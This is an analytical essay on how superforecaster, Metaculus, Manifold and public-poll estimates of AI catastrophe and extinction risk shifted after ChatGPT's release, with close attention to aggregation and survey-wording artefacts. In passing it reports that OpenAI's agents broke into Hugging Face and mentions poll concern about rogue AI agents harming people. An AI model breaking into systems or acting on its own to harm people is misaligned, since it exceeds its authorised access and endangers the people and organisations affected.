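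In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about AI progress. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, compared with the experts' 9%. By spring 2026, the LEAP superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. Assuming that a majority of the panel would agree this century that AGI exists, the superforecasters' median date for that agreement was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They also expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, two years earlier than the experts did.

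About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. Someone can expect this and still think catastrophe is more likely than they did before, so these answers don't show whether estimates of catastrophe rose or fell.

LEAP could properly count individual rises and falls for the first time by asking the same panellists the 2026 catastrophe question again before the panel's three years are up. But that count would start from what people believed three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. To compare with earlier views, the institute would have to go back to the 169 tournament participants.

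## Crowd forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

Unlike respondents to a one-time survey, users of a forecasting platform can change their forecasts at any time. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and enter a probability for an event. On Manifold, users buy and sell shares in an outcome with a play currency called mana, and the price serves as the forecast. One Metaculus forecast of an AI catastrophe this century doubled between June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, and September 2023. Some Metaculus forecasts have fallen since 2024, but they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

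### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus's main published figure is the community prediction, a median of users' latest forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. On a question with 384 forecasters, the newest 25 or so forecasts therefore hold half the total weight.

The community prediction can move a long way as users join and leave, even if nobody revises a forecast. This is a composition effect. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. A day later, Cedar forecasts 20%, which lowers the median to 60%. Bailey then withdraws, and the median falls to 50%, 20 points below where it started.

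Until November 2024, Metaculus also had a weighted forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which relied more on users with good track records. Metaculus says it also "extremised" this forecast, moving it away from 50%, to correct for systematic biases in people's judgement. This moved forecasts for unlikely events towards zero.

The weighted forecast was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. For questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted forecast scored 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 and 0.127 for all questions, but adds that the difference can be larger for some categories, such as AI.

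The two versions differed widely on catastrophes. One forum contributor calculated that the community predictions implied a 12.16% chance of losing at least 95% of humanity by 2100, while the weighted forecasts implied 3.66%.

### The rise between June 2022 and September 2023

The clearest comparison across ChatGPT's release uses the weighted version. In October 2018 a user called Tamay wrote the Ragnarök series, a set of Metaculus questions about disasters that might befall humanity. Tamay (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, combined the answers, and updated the figures on 19 June 2022 and 24 September 2023. The two events are:

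- **Catastrophe:** the human population falls by at least 10% in any period of five years or less.
- **Near-extinction:** the population falls by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within 25 years. Of 8 billion people, no more than 400 million would be left.

Under the rules quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, AI counts as the cause if the disaster results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

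| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, June 2022 | September 2023 | Near-extinction by 2100, June 2022 | September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Engineered pathogens and other biotechnology | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | 0.62% | – | – |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
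| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 1.52% | 0.11% | 0.13% |

Both AI figures slightly more than doubled. The June 2022 figure for catastrophe was not far above the superforecasters' median in that year's tournament, so this crowd was not unusually alarmed at the start.

The post's text doesn't match its updated table. The text puts the total risk of a catastrophe at about 17% and of near-extinction at 1.9%, assuming that the causes are independent. The same calculation with the September 2023 figures gives 12.2% and 3.7%. The 1.9% matches the June 2022 figures, but the 17% doesn't match the figures from either date.

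Most of the rise came from AI's share of the danger. The seven catastrophe risks added up to 9.7% in June 2022 and 12.7% in September 2023, an increase of about a third, while AI's share of that total rose from 32% to 49%, an increase of about half. Forecasters hardly changed their view of how deadly an AI catastrophe would be, since near-extinction's share of the AI risk only rose from 51% to 55%. If steerable models had reassured these forecasters, at least one of these figures should have fallen.

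June 2022 may have been a low starting point. In May 2021 a reader of the post put the sum of the weighted risks at about 14%, so the total fell before ChatGPT and then partly recovered. AI's own risk was probably higher in September 2023 than in 2021. The post's text calls nuclear war and engineered pathogens the most likely causes of a catastrophe. That is false for both columns of the table, so the text presumably dates from 2021. If AI ranked third or lower in a total of 14%, its risk was at most 4.7%, well below the 6.16% of September 2023.

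New users could explain some of the rise. The series had collected over 3,000 predictions when Tamay first wrote the post and around 5,000 by September 2023, but these totals don't show how many came from new users rather than people updating old forecasts. The estimated risk from biotechnology fell by almost a third, which is some evidence that the newcomers weren't just more pessimistic in general. That evidence is limited, because a forecaster who gives AI a larger share of future catastrophes has to give other causes less. The newcomers may also have been worried about AI in particular, especially if ChatGPT brought them to the question.

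The weighting makes turnover a less convincing explanation here than for the community prediction. Someone who joined Metaculus in early 2023 because a chatbot conversation had frightened them had no track record, so they presumably had little influence on the weighted forecast. Experienced users who had never answered these questions before could still have shifted it.

Nor can two readings fifteen months apart show whether ChatGPT or some other event of that period raised the forecast.

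### Readings since 2024

Only community predictions are available for the later years, and one has to multiply them to get a comparable event:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(any catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe)

The table combines forecasts from Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* and its companion questions with those in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* and a risk assessment by Arepo, Grilo and colleagues (2024). Brackets show the number of forecasters where known.

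| Date | Any catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause, given a catastrophe | Near-extinction, given an AI catastrophe | AI catastrophe by 2100 (product) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | 36% | – | – | – |
| September 2024 | – | 35% (368) | 65% | – |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% (226) | 11% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13% |
| October 2025 | 33% (413) | 27% (433) | – | 9% |
| November 2025 | 35% (413) | – | – | – |
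| June 2026 | – | 25% (468) | – | – |

The 6.16% from September 2023 is a weighted forecast, while the 11% from October 2024 is a product of community predictions, which were much higher than the weighted forecasts for these questions all along. The difference therefore doesn't show that the forecast nearly doubled again.

In the community predictions, the probability of an AI catastrophe fell from 11–13% to about 9% by October 2025. It was also about 9% in June 2026 if the chance of any catastrophe was still 35%. AI's share of that chance had fallen from 35% to 25% since September 2024. This is one of the few AI catastrophe forecasts that fell after ChatGPT's release, although the decline began at least two years later.

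Turnover among forecasters could account for the whole change. The question about AI's share gained 100 forecasters between September 2024 and June 2026. If none of the earlier 368 had updated, the newcomers would have held about 92% of the weight in the community prediction. Some of the earlier forecasters surely did update, but the community prediction doesn't show whether they raised or lowered their estimates. It also fluctuates a good deal. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) shows 30% with 384 forecasters, some time between October 2024 and March 2025, while *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found 40% at about the same time.

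Forecasts of severity have been even less stable. Around 2023, a commenter on a Manifold market reported that Metaculus put the probability that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity at 75%. In October 2024, the forecast was 68%, with 226 forecasters. It had fallen to 45% by the time the question had 241 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019).

This drop could reflect a change in who was forecasting rather than a large downward revision, such as by people who had come to expect AI disasters to be survivable. Fifteen newcomers among 241 forecasters can hold about 40% of the weight. Opinions were also far apart, with the middle half of forecasts running from 13% to 86%. When many forecasts are near the top or bottom, few lie around the median, and a modest change in the weights can move it a long way.

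### Questions about extinction itself

Other Metaculus questions ask about extinction or something very close to it:

| Question | Opened | Readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | November 2017 | 1.4% around 2023; 2% in March 2024; 1% in October and November 2025 (1,700–1,800 forecasters) |
| AI causes the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 | August 2024 | 1% in January 2025 (44 forecasters); 2% in October 2025 (76) |
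| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | July 2024 | 1% in October 2024 (70 forecasters); 7% in early 2025; 2% in October 2025 (142) |

*Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), the first of the three questions, is the only one that predates ChatGPT. It has far more forecasters than the others, but it covers extinction from any cause, and its forecast moves up and down by about a percentage point. Forum users have quoted it at 0.3% and 0.5% at other times.

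The second, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), appears to show the risk doubling in nine months. Rounding makes the size of the change uncertain, since a displayed 2% may be anything from 1.5% to just under 2.5%. Also, more than two-fifths of the later forecasters were new. With so few people, a newcomer who answers 5% can shift the forecast as much as an existing forecaster who changes their mind.

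The median hides most of the disagreement on this question. In January 2025 it was 1%, but Metaculus also displayed a mean of 19.1%. If every forecaster counted equally towards the mean, the 22 with the higher estimates must have averaged at least

(44 × 19.1% − 22 × 1%) ÷ 22 ≈ 37%

The community prediction is a median, so it would have stayed at 1% if all 22 had halved their estimates, from 37% to about 19%, or if they had all become much more worried.

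*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) went from 1% to 7% and back to 2% within about a year, while its number of forecasters doubled. A small and changing group of forecasters is a simpler explanation for this swing than news. It is hard to think of news that would have made extinction seven times as likely in the winter of 2024–25 and then reversed most of that increase.

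Metaculus forecasts on related questions often look contradictory, and some probably are. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people, but a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause. These forecasts could be consistent because a group that small might survive, and rounding can exaggerate the gap by turning 1.4% and 1.6% into 1% and 2%. But the two questions also had different forecasters.

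A larger discrepancy comes from Arepo and colleagues, who gave a rough Metaculus figure of 48% in March 2024 for humanity developing AGI by 2100 and the AGI killing more than 95% of people. The chance of the population falling by even 10% in a five-year period before 2100 was only 36%. The figures can both be right if much of the killing happens after 2100, but few people who expected AGI within decades probably assumed such a long delay.

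In other cases the events really are different. Multiplying the readings from early 2025 gives

33% × 40% × 50% = 6.6%

for near-extinction caused by AI, compared with 1–2% for extinction. A separate question put the chance of extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million at 22%. Taking 22% of 6.6% gives about 1.5%, so there is no contradiction unless AI would be much more likely than other dangers to finish off the survivors, which many people who worry about AI believe.

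Another question covers how existential risk depends on when AGI arrives. In early 2025 the forecasts were 50% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 29% for the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060 and 8% for the rest of the century. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* also reports about a 50% chance or more of AGI before 2030, depending on the definition. Multiplying the two gives a risk of at least 25% from that period alone. This doesn't contradict a 1% extinction forecast, because an existential catastrophe needn't involve any deaths, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters had become less worried about AI.

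### Nobody collects after extinction

Forecasting platforms reward accuracy, which doesn't work for extinction. If *p* is a user's honest probability of extinction, *q* the probability they enter, and *S*(*q*) their score if humanity survives, their expected reward is

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *S*(*q*)

The first term is zero because points have no value to a dead user. *S*(*q*) is highest when *q* is zero, so the best strategy is to enter the lowest probability allowed, whatever the user believes. A Metaculus user recommended this in a comment on the extinction question, more or less as a joke.

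Another commenter on Tamay's post thought some forecasters took such comments seriously. Pablo disagreed, pointing out that even if humanity survives to 2100, the points will almost certainly be worthless to today's users. He put the chance of Metaculus still existing at 6%, of a given user being alive at 1%, and of that user still caring at 15%. Together, these give a chance of about one in ten thousand. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh such a small reward.

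Pablo's reply is persuasive for questions that run until 2100, though it also means that forecasters have little to gain from thinking hard about them. His reply is weaker for questions with nearer deadlines, as he acknowledged. One example is the question about extinction five years after AGI, which closes at the start of 2036, when many of its forecasters will still want their points.

On Manifold the problem is worse because prices depend entirely on rewarding traders for correct bets. If the price in a sports market is too low, a trader can buy YES shares and profit when the team wins, but no one can collect on YES in a market on human extinction. A commenter on *AI doom markets* warned the creator of several such markets that they work as "mana-weighted polls". *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* also compares these prices to opinion polls, and adds that even NO shares are unattractive, because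 traders can earn more elsewhere than by locking up mana for years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid the problem with a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Manifold will cancel the market in 2027 if people are still around, but traders can take profits before then by buying and selling as the price changes, so they are betting more on future opinion about extinction than on extinction itself. In early 2025 Yudkowsky's market was at 13%, while a nearly identical one by the user Martin Randall was at 5%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that the incentives differ and that people who share Yudkowsky's views may be more likely to find his market.

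The person running another market thought the distortion was smaller than critics supposed. Most traders don't expect the world to end before 2030 and will bet as usual, and Manifold was then offering interest-free loans, which made it cheaper to hold a position for years. But an eight-point gap between two markets on the same event is larger than many of the changes one would look for in a price history.

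There doesn't seem to be a published Manifold price for AI extinction from before ChatGPT's release, so the platform can't supply a comparison like Tamay's. The earliest available discussion is on the market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, where traders argued around 2023 about a price of 14%. One of them defended it by multiplying Metaculus forecasts:

50% (weak AGI by 2027) × 48% (superintelligence within three years of it) × 50% (a bad transition) × 75% (near-extinction) × 40% (the survivors die out) ≈ 3.6%

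He argued that the true figure should be much higher because the steps are correlated. He also admitted that Metaculus's own forecast of extinction by 2100 was 1.4%, lower than the product he had calculated for this decade alone.

Later prices moved little. In early 2025, markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all at 12–13%. Those prices would make sense only if almost all the danger came before 2060 or if traders paid little attention to the dates. By June 2026, a market for 2100 run by James Dillard was at 14% with 814 traders, according to the listing *Manifold Creator*. These prices show no large fall, but traders with no way to profit from correcting them might have left them there whatever they believed.

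### Whether the faults cancel out

Most of these problems existed before and after ChatGPT. Users had no reward for predicting extinction in June 2022 or in September 2023, and related questions contradicted one another on both dates. As with the criticisms of ESPAI, faults that stay constant bias the level of a forecast more than its change, so it is still reasonable to believe that the crowd's estimate rose even if 3.06% and 6.16% are unreliable measures of danger.

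This defence works best for the reward problem on questions due in 2100, where the incentive was tiny throughout. It fails when the fault changes over time. Metaculus has revised its scoring rules and dropped the weighted forecast in 2024, so a series that spans those changes may move because of the method. News can also change who takes part, as ChatGPT's release may have done.

Discussion can also change extinction forecasts without any new evidence about AI. One Metaculus user said one of his comments had arguably moved the community's estimate on an extinction question by about 10%.

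A constant fault can also distort the size of a change if it multiplies the forecast instead of adding to it, as extremising does. Suppose, to simplify, that the weighted version raised the crowd's odds to the power of 1.5. A combined estimate of 9.1%, or odds of 1 to 10, would become 3.1%, and an estimate of 14% would become 6.2%. The published forecast would double when the underlying estimate rose by about half. The direction of the change would still be right, because extremising never turns a fall into a rise.

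Growing fear of AI could strengthen the incentive to forecast low on questions with near deadlines. Someone who moves their expected date for AGI from 2045 to 2028 may become more worried about extinction, but they also now expect the question about the five years after AGI to resolve while they still care about the points. If they act on that incentive, their published forecast can fall while their private estimate of the risk rises.

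## Public concern about AI extinction and why it moved differently from researchers' estimates

Most people have never put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe, so pollsters usually ask how worried they are and report the share who are worried. In American polls, general concern about AI jumped in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. Concern about extinction, however, fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose again, and by 2026 it had probably passed its earlier level.

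### The question about the end of the human race

In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it has repeated the question several times. The 2024 figure below is from the marketing site MarketingProfs, and the 2025 figures are from YouGov (2025).

| Dates | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
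| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |

The ten-point fall by the end of 2024 is at least twice its margin of error. The seven-point rise over the next six months is only slightly larger than its margin of nearly six points. In June 2025 concern was still three points below the first reading, a difference that could be due to chance.

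Concern about extinction was higher among people more familiar with AI. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. These differences make it less clear that steerable chatbots reassured the public and so caused the fall in public concern, even though many more people had tried a chatbot by the end of 2024 and most had presumably come to no harm.

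Age may partly explain why frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction than non-users. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over, and young people probably used the tools more. General anxiety is a less likely explanation, since frequent users and non-users were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons.

The first reading may also have been unusually high. In the larger April poll, the extinction question came after one about an open letter in which technology leaders called for a six-month pause in some AI development, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics said this could have frightened people, so YouGov ran the smaller poll. YouGov moved the pause question later, listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, as 10%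 did. The result was again 46%. The order of the questions evidently made little difference, but both polls were within weeks of the letter, when AI risk was in the news.

AI came fifth among the nine causes. About two-thirds of Americans were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, compared with 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change.

The evidence that public concern had risen by 2026 comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of the population, their rise alone would add almost five points to the national figure. National concern was therefore probably higher in 2026 than in 2023, unless moderates had become much less worried.

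### How far the level depends on wording

Other polls from 2026 can't extend this series because small changes in wording produce very different results. YouGov asked a separate question about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. The magazine *The Argument* asked voters whether extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about future AI systems that could threaten human survival.

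| Date in 2026 | Pollster or report | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February–March | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| 29 May–3 June | Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The near-tripling in these figures over the summer doesn't reliably measure how much fear of extinction grew, because a person who puts extinction at 2% can truthfully say both that it is unlikely and that the possibility concerns them. Some of the increase may still be real, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

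Headlines add to the confusion. On 16 September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). They seem to cover the same poll, but the second article says about two-thirds of respondents see a "moderate risk", which is milder than the "fear" in the first headline.

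Quinnipiac also asked which possibility concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The ability to steer AI systems is reassuring about autonomous agents, but not about people who would use AI to do harm.

### General concern and the speed of AI

Pew Research Center and Gallup each repeat a survey question about general attitudes toward AI. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. The figures below are from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

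| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | – |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% |

Pew's series is the only one here that began before ChatGPT's release. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the 2022 round began on 12 December, twelve days after the release. Most people had probably not tried the chatbot by then. Concern had risen by 14 points by the next round, from 31 July to 6 August 2023, and has hardly changed since.

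The total stayed stable while some age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so some people may have answered in several of these years, but the published percentages don't show how many changed their answers.

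Gallup's figure dipped and recovered, roughly as YouGov's extinction figure did, but general concern about AI is a poor substitute for concern about extinction. In Pew's 2023 survey, older people were more concerned (61% of those aged 65 or over, against 42% of those under 30), while in YouGov's extinction poll young people were twice as likely to be concerned as old people.

Questions about the speed of AI development measure something different. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September and published in October 2026. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that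 63% said "too quickly" in February.

The share of people who thought AI was advancing too quickly was similar in February and September, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Excluding them, the share was about 75% in February and about 65% in September. This probably isn't a real fall, because people who choose "not sure" when it is offered may lean towards "about right" when it isn't.

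About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll also called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. They may not all fear extinction, though. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the killer robots of *Terminator* but worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job.

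### Whether researchers' estimates stayed flat

ESPAI's median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both before and after ChatGPT, which fits the common contrast between an alarmed public and experts whose views haven't changed. But the mean and the tail share on the same question fell, and the Metaculus crowd doubled its forecast of an AI catastrophe between June 2022 and September 2023.

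The dates also make the contrast hard to test. ESPAI's published results stop in October 2023. YouGov's extinction series starts in April 2023, and its next reading in the table is from fourteen months after ESPAI's last. Only Pew has readings close to both the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds, but its question is about daily life, not extinction. These sources therefore can't show how public concern about extinction and researchers' estimates of it changed over the same period.

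Pew's 14-point jump was in general unease about AI, while the flat ESPAI median was an estimate of the probability of extinction. A researcher could also have become more uneasy, about deepfakes or students cheating, and still have answered 5%.

Experts seem more optimistic than the public about AI in general. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. That year, only 10% of the public told Pew they were more excited than concerned about AI.

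### Counting worried people and collecting probabilities

Polls and expert surveys can also move differently without any disagreement about the danger. Suppose that people call themselves concerned once their estimate of the risk reaches some private threshold. Then

share concerned = share of people whose estimate is at or above their threshold

The answers to ESPAI's general question show how sensitive this share is to the threshold. In 2023, 38% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 58% gave it at least 5%. If a frightening news story had lowered everyone's threshold for concern from 10% to 5%, the share of researchers telling a poll they were concerned would have risen from 38% to 58%, although nobody had revised an estimate. This 20-point rise is larger than any change in the national totals from YouGov, Pew or Gallup.

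By the same reasoning, researchers may have been at least as worried about extinction as the public. With a threshold of 5%, a larger share of them would have counted as concerned in October 2023 than the 46% of Americans who said they were in April.

Survey questions about concern are ambiguous. Some people probably answer with how much they worry, given how likely they think the event is, and others with how terrible it would be. This may help explain why, in April 2023, 37% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an asteroid ending the human race.

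Researchers' views can look similar to the public's when they rate concern instead of giving probabilities. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. In YouGov's poll of February and March 2026, 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. The scales and dates differ, so the near match is partly luck, but there is no sign here of a wide gap between the two groups.

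Voters probably are more likely than researchers to give very high estimates. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought extinction because of AI was likely, which normally means a chance of more than 50%. Only about one in ten of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance.

But many voters may use "likely" loosely. In YouGov's smaller April 2023 poll, 44% of people called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Voters who thought extinction likely also rarely named AI as a top issue. According to Jain, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI.

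### Whether the idea was new to the public

One explanation for the gap is that the public first took the idea seriously in 2023, when many researchers already had a view. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

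The statement's timing fits Pew's jump, which happened between December 2022 and August 2023, but it fits the extinction series less well. YouGov had already found 46% of Americans concerned about extinction in April 2023, before the statement was published, and eighteen months after publication the share was ten points lower. The statement could have caused a rise in the summer of 2023, but any effect seems to have faded by the end of 2024. ChatGPT and the open letter about a pause are more likely to have raised concern by April 2023, though without a poll from 2022 nobody can say by how much.

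The idea had already appeared in *Terminator* in 1984, but in 2023 well-known scientists and company leaders began making the warning. Machine learning researchers had less to learn from this, since almost half of ESPAI's respondents already gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in the summer of 2022, before any of these events. This could explain why the same news affected the public more, even though only about one researcher in ten had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines.

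### News, everyday harms and politics

If news coverage raises every kind of concern about AI, worries about extinction should rise and fall with the others, as they did in the spring of 2025. Between March and June, concern about extinction rose by six points in YouGov's polls. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings each rose by five points. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40% to 47%. New evidence about extinction would not obviously make people more worried about creativity, so a general shift in opinion against AI is the more natural explanation.

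This souring did not continue steadily. The share who expected negative effects was 45% in August 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 46% the following spring (YouGov, 2026).

Harm to people's own livelihoods is a less convincing cause. The share of American workers who worried about losing their job or some of their hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. Over roughly the same period, concern about extinction fell ten points and then regained most of the loss. Americans did become more pessimistic about jobs in the country as a whole. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But people can get that expectation from the news without having lost anything themselves.

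Politics seems to have mattered more by 2026. Liberals and conservatives had access to the same chatbots and news of the same incidents, yet concern about extinction rose by 19 points in one group and stayed level in the other. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split that September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, and some people may have adopted his position or reacted against it. Someone who becomes more worried for that reason has learned little about whether AI can be steered.

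The news also affects when pollsters ask about AI. CBS News, Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and YouGov all published or conducted polls on AI in September 2026, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. If polls cluster in alarming months, their headlines together will overstate how worried people usually are. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, says that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare and that most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time.

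### Experiments on what changes people's answers

Experiments can separate the effect of reading a warning from the effects of other events in the same months. In its smaller April 2023 poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned the fears raised in the open letter, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With about 330 people per version, differences of up to seven points could be due to chance. Because the question was about a policy, the result shows only that one sentence of warning has at most a modest effect on support for a pause.

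Longer exposure also produced no dramatic changes in Field's experiment, which used short readings, or at the Harvard event, which had no comparison group. Months of news could have a larger effect than a single text or talk.

Changing how people express a probability has a far greater effect. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues, showing college graduates the odds of other rare events lowered their estimates of extinction risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

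It isn't clear which format better measures what people believe. Someone who has to type a percentage may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer, even if they think extinction is about as likely as winning a lottery. A list of rare events gives that person a scale for tiny probabilities, but it may also suggest to everyone else that a tiny answer is the right one. Many people probably don't have a stable estimate for either format to measure.

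YouGov's question avoids the problem of format by not asking for a number, but the answers therefore don't show what probability a concerned person has in mind. It could be 5% or one in 20 million. Even a one in 20 million chance of extinction means 400 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, so a little concern wouldn't be unreasonable. The experiment is also a reason not to compare lay probabilities from differently designed surveys, since a new format could create a change many times larger than any real change in opinion.

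### Researchers' own explanation

In ESPAI, 59% of researchers in 2022 and 55% in 2023 attributed the public's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding of their work. Only 17% in 2023 thought misunderstanding played little or no part.

The jump in public concern that Pew measured came between those two rounds. If researchers had attributed it mainly to confusion, the 59% should have risen, but it didn't. Perhaps some of them thought the newly worried had valid concerns, or perhaps they gave public opinion little thought.

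The polls only weakly support the researchers' explanation. In YouGov's polls, people who used AI often or said they knew a great deal about it were more afraid of extinction, whereas they should be less afraid if fear came mainly from misunderstanding. But people who often use chatbots may not understand AI research, and those who say they know a great deal may be wrong. Regular users were also more hopeful about AI's effect on society. In June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected that effect to be positive, about twice the share of all Americans.
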